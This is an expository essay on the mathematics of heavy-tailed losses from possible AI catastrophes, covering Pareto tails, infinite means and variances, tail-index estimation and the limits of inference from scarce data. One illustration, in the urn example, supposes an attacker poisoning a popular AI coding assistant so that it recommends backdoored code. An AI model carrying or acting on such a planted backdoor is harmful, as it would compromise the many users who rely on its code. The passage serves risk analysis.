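# Heavy-tailed losses from AI catastrophes and why their mean and variance are unknown

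## Loss distributions, heavy tails and moments

A loss distribution gives the probability of losses of every size, in money or in lives, from one event or over one period. Insurers use it to set premiums, and regulators use it to decide how much capital an insurer must hold. Both usually work from summary numbers called moments, chiefly the mean (the average loss) and the variance (how widely losses scatter around that average). For house fires or car accidents, an actuary can compute the mean and variance from thousands of past claims.

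Nobody can estimate the mean or variance of losses from AI catastrophes using past records. An AI catastrophe is an event that AI causes or enables and whose losses are far larger than any AI-related loss on record, such as a mass-casualty attack or the failure of critical infrastructure. By definition, there are no past examples. The losses may also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are likely enough to make the variance, or even the mean, infinite. In addition, the list of possible events is incomplete. Distinguishing these three problems requires some of the mathematics of losses.

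### Frequency and severity

Actuaries in every line of business start from the same model, which Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, set out for cyberattacks. Over a period, say a year, a random number N of loss events happens (the frequency), and each event causes a loss Z of random size (the severity). The total loss is the sum

S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

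The model assumes that the losses are independent draws from one distribution, and that the number of events has no bearing on their size. Writing E for the mean and Var for the variance, two results known as Wald's formulas then hold:

E[S] = E[N] · E[Z]
Var(S) = E[N] · Var(Z) + Var(N) · E[Z]²

Most simple versions take N from a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a constant average rate λ. S is then a compound Poisson sum. The mean and the variance of a Poisson count both equal λ, and Var(Z) is E[Z²] − E[Z]², so the formulas shrink to

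E[S] = λE[Z] and Var(S) = λE[Z²].

Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), gave an example in August 2026 that fits this model. An insurer holds 10,000 cyber policies. Each year about 2% of the policyholders suffer a contained incident, such as ransomware on a single network, at an average cost of $250,000. So λ is 200 and the expected total is $50 million. If every claim cost exactly the average, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would be about $3.5 million, and the insurer could be fairly confident that the total would fall between $43 million and $57 million.

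Expected loss is the frequency of events, λ, multiplied by the mean loss per event. Halving λ halves the expected loss if that mean is finite, but if the mean is infinite, the expected loss stays infinite however rare the events are.

The assumptions are fragile. Awiszus and colleagues warn that cyber incidents can strike many policyholders at once, that the threats change quickly, and that claims data are scarce; they also cite evidence that firms which suffer more hacking breaches tend to suffer worse ones. One repair is to let λ itself vary at random, which raises the variance of N above its mean and so raises the variance of the total. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, apply the compound Poisson model to AI catastrophes and concede that real events are likelier to come in bursts, for instance after attackers discover a new exploit. (One variance formula in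 the body of their paper omits the square on the mean loss. The appendix has it right.)

### Tails and quantiles

The survival function P(X > x) is the probability that a loss X exceeds an amount x. Its behavior at large x is the tail of the distribution. Under an exponential distribution, each extra million dollars multiplies the survival function by the same fraction, so the probability of a very large loss is negligible. The survival function of a heavy-tailed distribution falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every t above zero.

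The simplest heavy-tailed case is the Pareto distribution. For losses above a minimum m,

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α).

The power α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Doubling a loss threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 2^α, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Insurers have modeled large losses this way since the 1920s, according to Charpentier and Flachaire's *Pareto models for risk management* (2019). They add that real losses usually follow the formula only far out in the tail, perhaps above the 99.9th percentile. Statisticians therefore use a wider family of Pareto-type tails, in which the survival function is x^(−α) times a slowly varying factor L(x), meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any fixed t > 0.

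A quantile is the loss that events exceed with a stated probability. One event in a hundred exceeds the 99th percentile, for example. Financial firms call the same quantity Value at Risk. For a Pareto distribution the quantile at level p is

Q(p) = m(1 − p)^(−1/α),

and it is a finite number for every p below 1, even where the mean is not.

Suppose that the smallest loss of interest is $1 million. Three values of α then give very different risks:

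| | α = 3 | α = 1.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $1.3 million | $1.6 million | $2.4 million |
| 99th percentile | $4.6 million | $21.5 million | $316 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $10 million | $100 million | $5.6 billion |
| Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Mean | $1.5 million | $3 million | infinite |
| Standard deviation | $0.87 million | infinite | not defined, as the mean is infinite |

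The three columns have similar medians, so someone who saw only a handful of ordinary losses would struggle to tell them apart, although a billion-dollar loss is four million times more likely in the last column than in the first. An exponential distribution with the same $3 million mean as the middle column has a 99.9th percentile of $21 million, about a fifth of the Pareto figure, and its chance of exceeding $1 billion is about 1 in 10^145.

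### Why some moments are infinite

The nth moment of a loss is the average of its nth power, E[Xⁿ]. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is the second moment minus the square of the mean. Dividing losses into bands, each running from some amount to ten times that amount, shows how a mean can be infinite. Moving up one band multiplies the losses by 10 and divides their probability by 10^α, so the band's contribution to the mean changes by a factor of 10^(1−α). With α = 1.5, that factor is 0.32. The band from $1 million to $10 million adds $2.05 million to the mean, the next adds $0.65 million, the one after it adds $0.21 million, and the total converges to $3 million. With α = 0.8, the factor is 1.58. The same bands add $2.3 million, $3.7 million and $5.9 million, and because each further band adds more than the one before, the mean is infinite.

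The general rule comes from the Pareto density, αm^α/x^(α+1). Counting only losses up to some amount T, the nth moment is

αm^α · (T^(n−α) − m^(n−α)) / (n − α) for n ≠ α.

If n is below α, the term in T vanishes as T grows, leaving the finite value αmⁿ/(α − n). If n is above α, the term in T grows without limit. If n equals α, the expression becomes αm^α · ln(T/m), which also grows without limit, though slowly. The nth moment of a Pareto distribution is therefore infinite exactly when α ≤ n, as Chen and Wang (2024) state in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*. The mean is finite only when α is above 1, and the variance only when α is above 2.

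A heavy tail does not by itself make any moment infinite. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, is heavy-tailed and has finite moments of every order. Nor does an infinite mean require anything exotic. Chen and Wang point out that if U is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean. (It is a Pareto variable with m = 1 and α = 1.)

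No actual loss can be infinite, because the world has a limited amount of money and a limited number of people. Chen and Wang accept this but defend infinite-mean models, those with a tail index of at most 1, arguing that they often fit the data better. An analyst can always make the mean finite by capping the losses, but they warn that the results may then vary or mislead. In the example above, when α = 0.8, the mean depends mostly on the analyst's choice of cap. It is about $16 million with a cap at $1 billion, $75 million with a cap at $1 trillion, and $195 million with a cap at $100 trillion. When α = 1.5, the mean stays between $2.9 million and $3 million under all three caps.

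One more distribution recurs in work on catastrophes. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that extrapolates from the largest observations to larger ones not yet seen, discards everything below a high threshold u and models the amount y by which losses exceed it. The standard model is the generalized Pareto distribution,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. For a Pareto-type tail ξ = 1/α, so the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1 and the variance once ξ reaches ½. The three columns of the table correspond to ξ of 0.33, 0.67 and 1.25. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into the exponential distribution, and a negative ξ puts a ceiling on losses. Charpentier and Flachaire note that both conventions are in use, so a reader has to check whether a published "tail index" is α or ξ.

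The model rests on a theorem that Pickands, and Balkema and de Haan, proved in the 1970s. For most heavy-tailed distributions, the excesses over a threshold approach a generalized Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. The theorem gives only the family of distributions, so ξ and β must be estimated from observed losses above the threshold.

### Three meanings of "unknown"

Carpenter and colleagues give four kinds of AI catastrophe as examples: disruption of critical infrastructure such as air or sea transport, compromise of energy systems, the design and release of new pathogens, and military escalation. They write that each kind may have its own loss distribution, whose "moments, variances, and tail properties are unknown". They support this with an argument rather than data, reasoning that such events have not happened and that analysts have not thought of many of them.

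If the kinds of catastrophe differ, the total loss has the heaviest of their tails. Charpentier and Flachaire explain that the sum of two independent power-law losses has the smaller of their two tail indices. A single kind of catastrophe with α of 1 or less would therefore make the mean of all AI losses infinite, even if every other kind had a finite mean.

The word "unknown" can mean three things here, and each calls for a different response.

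A moment can be known and still be infinite. Someone who knew that m was $1 million and α was 0.8 would know every quantile of the loss, and would know that the mean was infinite. They would still have no finite number to put into λE[Z], and more data would not supply one. Carpenter and colleagues exclude this case from their formal model by assuming that the mean loss is finite. They also derive moments from a moment-generating function (the average of e^(sZ), as a function of s). The standard derivation requires that function to be finite on both sides of zero, which is possible only if the tail falls at least exponentially fast. That assumption would exclude all heavy tails. Their claim that the tail is unknown is therefore broader than the model they build on it.

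A moment may instead be finite but impossible to estimate from the data, most obviously when there are no recorded losses. A heavy tail can make estimation nearly as hard even when there are records, because the Pareto mean, αm/(α − 1), is very sensitive to the tail index α near 1. With a minimum loss m of $1 million, an α of 1.1 gives a mean of $11 million, 1.05 gives $21 million and 1.01 gives $101 million, so an error in the second decimal place of α can change the mean several-fold. The data also cannot settle whether the true α is above 1, as a finite mean requires. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) lists real losses that infinite-mean models fit better than finite-mean ones, but cautions that nobody can be sure such a model generated them.

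The list of events may also be incomplete. A moment is an average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that there is nothing to average when nobody can say what the outcomes are. They sort catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has yet imagined. An insurer with a century of claims would not need a list of causes, because it could fit a distribution directly to the recorded losses, whether in dollars or deaths. Without such a record, analysts have to build the distribution up from causes, and their estimate omits losses from any cause that nobody has thought of.

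The usual terms for losses without usable probabilities come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes across a group of instances is known, either by calculation, as with a die, or from past statistics, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which the distribution is not known, generally because the situation is too unusual to belong to any group. Unlike calculated or statistical probabilities, estimates have, in Knight's view, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances".

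Gen Re applies the distinction to AI with two urns, an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg. A clear urn holds 20 marbles, exactly one of them amber, so a bet on amber has a known 1 in 20 chance of winning and a fair price. A frosted urn holds 20 marbles in an unknown mix. The contained cyber incidents described earlier are like draws from the clear urn. Suppose instead that 4,000 of the 10,000 policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and someone poisons its underlying model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. This is like a draw from the frosted urn, because no insurer has a record of such an event and any probability a pricing model gives it is an assumption. Each policy pays at most $2 million, so the insurer's loss cannot exceed $8 billion. All the moments of that loss are therefore finite, but they still cannot be estimated.

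Writers disagree about whether Knightian uncertainty covers events that nobody has listed. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, applies the term to a regulator who knows that an action might lead to bad outcomes A to E but cannot assign them probabilities. He sets aside ignorance, in which the regulator does not know the kinds or sizes of the harms, though he says some authors include it in Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and colleagues likewise hold that AI goes beyond Knight's concept, because even the list of possible events is incomplete. Knight did mention occurrences so revolutionary that no one expects them, but only as an afterthought to a list of other factors. The narrower usage, which reserves "Knightian uncertainty" for known events without probabilities and calls the rest "unlisted events", is clearer.

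Knight also thought the line between risk and uncertainty was a matter of degree. He observed that nothing in experience is wholly unique, so analysts can always form a class of comparable cases if they accept a looser similarity. They do this when they use records of pandemics or cyberattacks to estimate losses from AI catastrophes, and the accuracy of their estimates is limited by how closely those events resemble AI catastrophes.

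Insurers seem to handle catastrophes better when they have at least considered them beforehand. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examined how insurers have priced catastrophes and found that they coped well, and stayed profitable, with dangers they had recognized but could not measure precisely, such as damage to a nuclear reactor core and a large accumulation of cyber losses. They were blindsided by events they had not considered at all, such as the scale that coordinated terrorism reached on September 11, 2001, and the knock-on effects of COVID-19 on cyber and business-interruption cover. Their profits on recognized dangers may not show that they priced them well, though, because cover against a rare catastrophe looks profitable in every year without one, even if the premium was too low.

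## Theory: what a finite sample shows about a heavy tail

Suppose insurers had a record of 100 AI catastrophes, with losses that were independent draws from one Pareto distribution. They could still get the mean badly wrong, because if the tail is heavy enough, most of the mean comes from losses so rare that a sample of 100 usually contains none of them.

### The share of the mean that comes from rare events

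Under a Pareto distribution, events exceed the loss m·v^(−1/α) with probability v. Adding up these losses over all v from 0 to 1 gives the mean. Stopping at v = p gives the part that comes from the rarest fraction p of events:

∫₀ᵖ m·v^(−1/α) dv = m·p^(1−1/α) / (1 − 1/α).

At p = 1 this is the whole mean, so the share that comes from the rarest fraction p is

p^(1−1/α), for α above 1.

The largest 1% of events account for 4.6% of the mean when α = 3, 22% when α = 1.5, and 66% when α = 1.1. At α = 1.1, the largest 0.1% alone account for 53%.

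With α = 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million, the true mean is $11 million. A sample of 100 losses has a 90% chance (0.999^100) of including none of the largest 0.1% of losses, and such samples average about $5 million. The remaining samples contain at least one loss above $534 million, which alone adds more than $5 million to the average, so most of them overstate the mean. Roughly nine in ten insurers that based their premiums on a record of 100 losses would set them too low.

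When α is between 1 and 2, a sample average becomes more accurate only slowly as data accumulate. Its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α−1), so halving the error takes 2^(α/(α−1)) times as many losses. That is 8 times as many for α = 1.5 and about 2,000 times as many for α = 1.1, compared with 4 times as many when the variance is finite.

The variance is even harder to estimate than the mean, because the square of a Pareto loss with tail index α is also Pareto, with tail index α/2. A loss with α = 2.2 therefore has a finite variance, but its second moment is as concentrated in rare events as the mean of a loss with α = 1.1.

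In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, Taleb (2020) splits each moment at the largest loss in the sample and calls the part from larger losses hidden. For 100 losses with α = 1.1, the hidden part averages 63% of the mean. Taleb proposes estimating α first and then computing the mean as αm/(α − 1), which uses the shape of the tail to account for losses larger than any in the sample. In simulations with α = 1.2, this estimate was closer to the true mean than the sample average was. But the method discards any estimate of α at or below 1, so it assumes that the mean is finite.

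### Peaks over threshold

The usual way to estimate the shape of a tail is the peaks-over-threshold method, which rests on the theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For an exact Pareto distribution the theorem is simple algebra. Among losses above a threshold u, the probability of exceeding u by more than y is

((u + y)/u)^(−α) = (1 + y/u)^(−α),

which is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. A Pareto-type tail brings in an extra factor, L(u + y)/L(u). If y grows in proportion to u, that factor approaches 1 as the threshold rises, and the same formula holds in the limit. The full theorem covers thinner tails too. Its condition is that the largest of n losses, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution as n grows.

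*Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) applies the method to 2,156 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, each of more than 1 million kroner.

The first step is to choose the threshold u. If excesses over u follow a generalized Pareto distribution, then so do excesses over any higher threshold, with the same ξ. If ξ is below 1, their average also rises linearly with the threshold. McNeil plotted the average excess against the threshold, saw the plot straighten at around 10 million kroner, and set u there for a first model. That left k = 109 of the n = 2,156 losses above the threshold.

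The second step is to fit the distribution to the 109 excesses. McNeil used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable, and got ξ = 0.50 and β = 7.0 million kroner.

The third step is to extrapolate. The fraction k/n estimates the probability of exceeding the threshold, and the fitted distribution supplies the rest:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

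Solving for x gives the quantile at level p:

Q(p) ≈ u + (β/ξ) · [((n/k)(1 − p))^(−ξ) − 1].

For the 99.9th percentile this comes to 95 million kroner. McNeil then repeated the exercise with other thresholds, and also with one loss taken out or put in (amounts are in millions of kroner):

| Threshold | Losses above it | ξ (standard error) | 99.5th percentile | 99.9th percentile | 99.99th percentile |
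|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 (0.07) | 44 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 46 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 (0.10) | 43 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 40 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 38 | 103 | 477 |
| 10, without the largest loss | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 37 | 77 | 201 |
| 10, with an invented loss of 350 | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 44 | 118 | 469 |

At a threshold of 10, the estimate of ξ is almost exactly ½, the point where the variance becomes infinite. Removing one fire moves the estimate below ½, and adding one moves it above. At a threshold of 20, the 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.13 to 1.23, which includes values for which even the mean is infinite. So 11 years of nearly complete records on an ordinary hazard do not show whether the variance is finite. McNeil mentions a common pricing rule that adds a multiple of the variance to the expected payout,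 and cautions that with heavy tails the moments used in the rule may not exist or may be very large.

The analyst has to choose the threshold, because the theorem does not specify it. Setting it too low biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that do not follow the limiting formula, while setting it too high leaves too few losses to fit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 procedures for making this choice. They put the practical minimum at about 20 losses above the threshold, whatever the size of the full record, and observe that analysts often ignore the uncertainty that the choice of threshold introduces.

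### The Hill estimator

For Pareto-type tails there is a simpler estimator. If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, the logarithm of X/u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. Averaging those logarithms over the k largest losses therefore estimates ξ. Write X₍₁₎ for the largest loss, X₍₂₎ for the next, and so on. The Hill estimator uses the (k+1)th largest loss as the threshold:

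ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(X₍ᵢ₎ / X₍ₖ₊₁₎), summing over i = 1, …, k,

and the estimate of the tail index is α̂ = 1/ξ̂. Its standard error is approximately α/√k.

With ten tail losses and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.47 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.4. That interval includes all three cases that matter to an insurer: an infinite mean, a finite mean with infinite variance, and a finite variance. It relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for so few losses. *Threshold Selection in Univariate Extreme Value Analysis* (2019) shows that, apart from bias, ξ̂ follows a gamma distribution. Using the gamma distribution shifts the interval to about 0.7 to 2.6, which still includes all three cases.

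The formula also gives the number of tail losses needed to exclude a value. If the estimate is 1.5, excluding both 1 and 2 takes about 35 tail losses. If it is 1.1, excluding 1 takes about 465. A record would need more than 9,000 losses to include that many tail losses if the Pareto formula held for its top 5%.

The standard error leaves out bias, which arises when the k largest losses do not yet follow the Pareto formula. Belzile and Davison note that the size of this bias is unknown in applications. Their example uses summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. As they included more observations in the Hill estimator, the rainfall it implied for a once-in-a-century day kept rising, while estimates from the generalized Pareto distribution stayed roughly level.

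### Telling a Pareto tail from a log-normal one

The maximum-to-sum test asks directly whether a moment is finite. To test the moment of order q, an analyst raises each loss to the power q and tracks the ratio

R = (largest Xᑫ so far) / (sum of all Xᑫ so far)

as the record grows. If the moment is finite, R tends to zero, because no single loss matters in the long run. If R stays high, the moment may be infinite. Taleb applied this to daily movements of the S&P 500 share index. Over 50 years, a single day accounted for more than 80% of the measured kurtosis, a statistic based on fourth powers, and Taleb concluded that the fourth moment is infinite.

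R can stay high even in very large samples when the moment is finite. For a Pareto loss with α = 1.1, the largest of n losses grows roughly as n^(1/α) and the sum grows roughly as n. Their ratio, R, therefore shrinks only as n^(−1/11), and each halving of R takes about 2,000 times as much data.

Log-normal losses can produce the same pattern, although all their moments are finite. Cirillo and Taleb used the test on the death tolls of 72 historical epidemics in arguing that the tail is Pareto-type with an infinite mean. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution to the same death tolls (cut off below 1,000 deaths), simulated 72 epidemics from it, and arranged them so that the largest simulated epidemic took the place of the largest real one, and so on down. The maximum-to-sum ratio and the average excess over a rising threshold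 both behaved much as they did in the real data. A power law fitted the 21 largest epidemics about as well as a log-normal did, but the log-normal fitted significantly better when smaller epidemics were included.

The density of a Pareto loss falls as x^(−α−1). Near any given x, a log-normal density also falls like a power of x, with (ln x − μ)/σ² in place of α, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the loss. When σ is large, this quantity changes little across the data, so the two shapes look alike. In Corral's fit σ is 3.58, so a tenfold larger death toll raises the apparent α by only 0.18. That slow rise is one of the few visible signs of a log-normal, and Corral did find that the estimated α kept growing as the cutoff rose. Heyde and Kou (2004), in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, likewise conclude that popular methods have surprising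 difficulty separating power-law from exponential-type tails, and that telling them apart clearly takes particularly large samples.

Choosing the wrong distribution can lead to large errors in estimates of extreme losses. McNeil also fitted both distributions to the whole Danish record. The log-normal put the one-in-10,000 fire at 239 million kroner, and the Pareto put it at 1,453 million. Even if epidemic deaths are log-normal, so that their mean is finite, 72 observations are far too few to measure it. Under Corral's fit, the largest 1% of epidemics account for about 88% of the mean, more than under a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1.

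### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

All these methods assume something about the tail. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose an analyst assumes only that the mean is finite, and tests a claimed value of the mean using a test that wrongly rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time. That test also rejects a false claim at most 5% of the time, so it is no better than rejecting at random one time in twenty.

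The proof mixes a tiny chance of an enormous loss into an ordinary distribution. Let F be any loss distribution with a mean of $3 million. Construct a second distribution, G, which draws from F with probability 1 − ε and otherwise produces a loss of size h. The mean of G is

(1 − ε) · $3 million + εh,

and a suitable h makes this any larger number, say $1 billion. A sample of n losses from G consists entirely of draws from F with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and in that case nothing in the data distinguishes the two. Now take a test of the claim that the mean is $1 billion. Under G the claim is true, so the test rejects it at most 5% of the time. The rejection probability under G is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ times the rejection probability under F, so the latter is at most 5%/(1 − ε)ⁿ. Letting ε shrink to zero, while h grows to keep the mean of G at $1 billion, brings that limit down to 5%. But F has a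 mean of $3 million, so the test almost never catches a claim that is wrong by a factor of more than 300.

A loss does not have to be absurdly large to change the mean without appearing in the sample. If a loss h of about $100 trillion is mixed into a distribution with probability ε of 1 in 100,000, the mean rises by about $1 billion, but 99.9% of samples of 100 do not include that loss. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) states the more general result that distributions with any chosen mean lie arbitrarily close to every other distribution. Assuming that all the moments are finite does not remove the problem, because they remain finite when one fixed loss is mixed in.

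The theorem also implies that no sample gives a nontrivial upper confidence bound on the mean of a nonnegative quantity without further restrictions on its distribution. Chen (2023) explains this in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, along with the same result for the variance. The argument covers sampling plans in which the analyst keeps collecting data until satisfied.

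Lower limits are different. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that a test of whether the mean of nonnegative data exceeds a given value can be valid at any sample size with no assumption about the tail. It works because a small mean leaves little room for large losses. Divide each loss by the claimed mean and call the results x₁ to xₙ. One of their statistics is the smallest value, over t between 0 and 1, of

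1 / [(1 + t(x₁ − 1)) · … · (1 + t(xₙ − 1))],

and a value of 5% or less rejects the claim that the mean is no higher than stated. Ten losses that all come in at 1.35 times the claimed mean are enough, since 1.35^(−10) is just under 5%. An insurer's own claims can therefore prove that its premium is below the expected loss, but no number of claims can prove that the premium is high enough, unless the insurer assumes something about the tail.

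Statisticians get around the theorem by adding assumptions about the distribution. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) assumes that the tails follow extreme value theory, and mentions known limits on the data as another approach. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) requires a known upper bound on some moment higher than the first. For AI catastrophes, any of these assumptions would have to come from outside the loss record, and the resulting estimate of the mean would be only as reliable as the assumption.

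### Zero events

No AI catastrophe has been recorded, but the rule of three still gives an upper bound on their rate. If catastrophes arrive as a Poisson process at a constant yearly rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t years is e^(−λt). This falls to 5% when λt = ln 20 ≈ 3, so t years without an event rule out rates above about 3/t with 95% confidence.

About four years passed between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the end of 2026. Four years without a catastrophe only put an upper bound of about 0.75 a year on the rate, or one catastrophe every 16 months. Lowering that bound to one a century would take 300 years without a catastrophe, and the rate would have to stay constant throughout. AI systems in 2026 are far more capable and more widely used than in 2022, so the earlier years may be weaker evidence about the current rate.

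The rule is best known in medicine, where doctors who see no complications in n patients infer that the risk per patient is below 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths, as a reminder that a complication can still happen even if none occurred in a series of operations.

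The rule gives an upper bound, which is higher than a best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that the rule is deliberately pessimistic and that the pessimism compounds when analysts combine several such figures. They propose 2/(5n) as a point estimate instead, which would give 0.1 a year if each year counts as one trial.

Bayesian estimates also differ, depending on the prior, the distribution an analyst gives the rate before looking at the data. After four years without an event, a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible gives an average rate of 0.25 events a year. Another common prior, which weights each rate λ by 1/√λ, gives 0.125, though both are treated as neutral. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns of this conflict and argues for putting whatever real information exists into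 the prior. It adds that using a 95% bound for caution can backfire when the figure is used in a further calculation or decision.

We can't infer severity from these figures, because the probability of an empty record, e^(−λt), depends only on the rate λ and the length of the record t. It is the same whether the typical catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $10 trillion, so a bound on λ does not bound the expected loss.

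By the rule of three, a record of 100 losses could still be missing a kind of event that makes up to 3% of all events. Even if no loss could exceed $100 trillion, such events could raise the mean loss by as much as $3 trillion.

### Quantiles inside the range of the data

A sample can give reliable bounds on a quantile even when the tail is heavy, as long as the quantile lies within the range of the recorded losses. If the loss distribution is continuous, each loss has a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th percentile. Of 100 independent losses, the number above the 90th percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10, and falls between 5 and 16 about 96% of the time. The 90th percentile therefore lies between the 17th-largest and the 5th-largest loss with about 96% confidence. This interval requires no assumption about the tail, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $100 trillion loss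 would hardly affect the 90th percentile.

The method can put an upper limit on a quantile only if the record contains at least one loss above it. The chance that n losses include at least one above the quantile at level p is 1 − pⁿ, which reaches 95% when n is about 3/(1 − p), a form of the rule of three. Reaching 95% therefore takes about 300 losses for the 99th percentile and about 3,000 for the 99.9th.

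Beyond that point an analyst has to extrapolate, and the error grows quickly with distance. Suppose again that the Hill estimator uses the ten largest of 100 losses and that the interval for α runs from 0.7 to 2.6. The 95th percentile then lies between 1.3 and 2.6 times the threshold, but the 99.9th lies between 6 and 600 times the threshold. The error also grows with distance in McNeil's fire data. About 11 of the fires exceeded the 99.5th percentile, and estimates of that percentile range from 38 to 46 million kroner across all five thresholds. Estimates of the one-in-10,000 loss range from 306 to 770 million. The average payout on a policy covering only the part of each loss between 50 and 200 million kroner was also fairly stable, at 0.13 to 0.24 million per fire, because the upper limit removes the far tail.

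No AI catastrophes have been recorded, so even the median loss has to be estimated from other evidence.

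## Theory: reasons to expect heavy tails in AI losses

There are no loss records, so the case for a heavy tail has to come from theory. Some writers argue that AI systems have thresholds beyond which losses jump. Others point out that thousands of companies depend on the same few models, so one fault could hit all of them at once. An older argument from economics, which applies to any poorly understood danger, is that accounting for uncertainty about the parameters of a loss distribution makes the tail of the forecast heavier.

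### Thresholds

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a single control parameter, which might be its computing power, its degree of autonomy or the intensity of attacks on it. Below a critical threshold, the system stays in a safe state and the loss is zero. Above the threshold, it moves to a new state x, and the loss is |x|^p for some power p. The parameter varies at random and sometimes exceeds the threshold. Perrier concludes that the loss has a Pareto-like tail, and that limiting the probability of a very large loss is effectively the same as limiting the probability of crossing the threshold.

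The conclusion depends on how x behaves near the threshold. Perrier allows x to be proportional to either d^(−m) or d^m, where d = c − c₀ is the distance past the threshold and m is positive. These two forms lead to very different tails.

Suppose first that x is proportional to d^(−m). The loss is Kd^(−mp) for some constant K, so it is enormous just past the threshold and smaller further out. It exceeds y when d is less than (K/y)^(1/(mp)). For large y that is a very short interval, over which the probability density of c barely changes from its value at the threshold, f(c₀). Therefore

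P(Y > y) ≈ f(c₀) · (K/y)^(1/(mp)).

This is a Pareto tail with index 1/(mp). It arises whenever the parameter's density is positive and continuous at the threshold, even if the parameter is confined to a narrow range. The mean is finite only if mp is below 1, and the variance only if mp is below ½. With m = ½, a loss proportional to x has an index of 2 and an infinite variance, and a loss proportional to x² has an index of 1 and an infinite mean.

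Now suppose that x is proportional to d^m. The loss is Kd^(mp), which starts at zero and grows with distance. It exceeds y when d is greater than (y/K)^(1/(mp)), so

P(Y > y) = P(c > c₀ + (y/K)^(1/(mp))).

Very large losses now require very large values of c. If c has a maximum, so does the loss. If the tail of c is exponential, every moment of the loss is finite. The loss has a Pareto tail only if c has one, and if the index of c is a, the index of the loss is a/(mp). With m = ½ and p = 1, the loss has index 2a, so its tail is thinner than that of c.

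Perrier's own example is of this growing kind. It uses the fold, a standard form from catastrophe theory (the mathematics of systems that change abruptly as conditions change smoothly), with the potential

V(x) = x³ − cx.

The system settles at x = √(c/3), where the potential's slope, 3x² − c, is zero and its curvature, 6x, is positive. This state exists only when c is above zero, and it moves away from zero continuously as c rises. When c is negative, the potential has no minimum, so there is no safe state on that side of the threshold.

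The proof combines steps from both cases. It equates P(Y > y) with the probability that c exceeds c₀ plus an offset that supposedly shrinks to zero as y grows. A shrinking offset belongs to the case where losses diverge at the threshold, but in that case large losses come from values of c between c₀ and c₀ plus the offset, not from values above that range. Taken literally, the equation would make P(Y > y) approach the probability of crossing the threshold instead of zero, and every crossing would bring an infinite loss. Perrier later derives an offset proportional to y^(1/(mp)), which grows with y. This is correct for losses that grow from the threshold, but it contradicts the earlier step. The last step then derives a heavy tail for losses by assuming that c has a suitable heavy tail.

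One part of the theorem still holds. A large loss requires a crossing, so the probability of a large loss is at most the probability of a crossing, and may be far lower.

Climate science offers a real formula that diverges at a threshold. The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, discusses work by Roe and Baker in which doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere warms the planet by

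1.2/(1 − g) °C,

where g is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming. As g approaches 1, warming diverges with mp = 1. A bell curve for g therefore gives warming a Pareto-type tail with an index of 1, even though the bell curve itself has a thin tail. Weitzman puts a 1% chance on g exceeding 0.88, which corresponds to 10 °C. Adding 0.067 to g, an estimate of the effect of greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, raises the 1% figure to 22.6 °C. The formula is a linear approximation that must fail before g reaches 1, since no planet warms infinitely, so the Pareto tail must end somewhere too.

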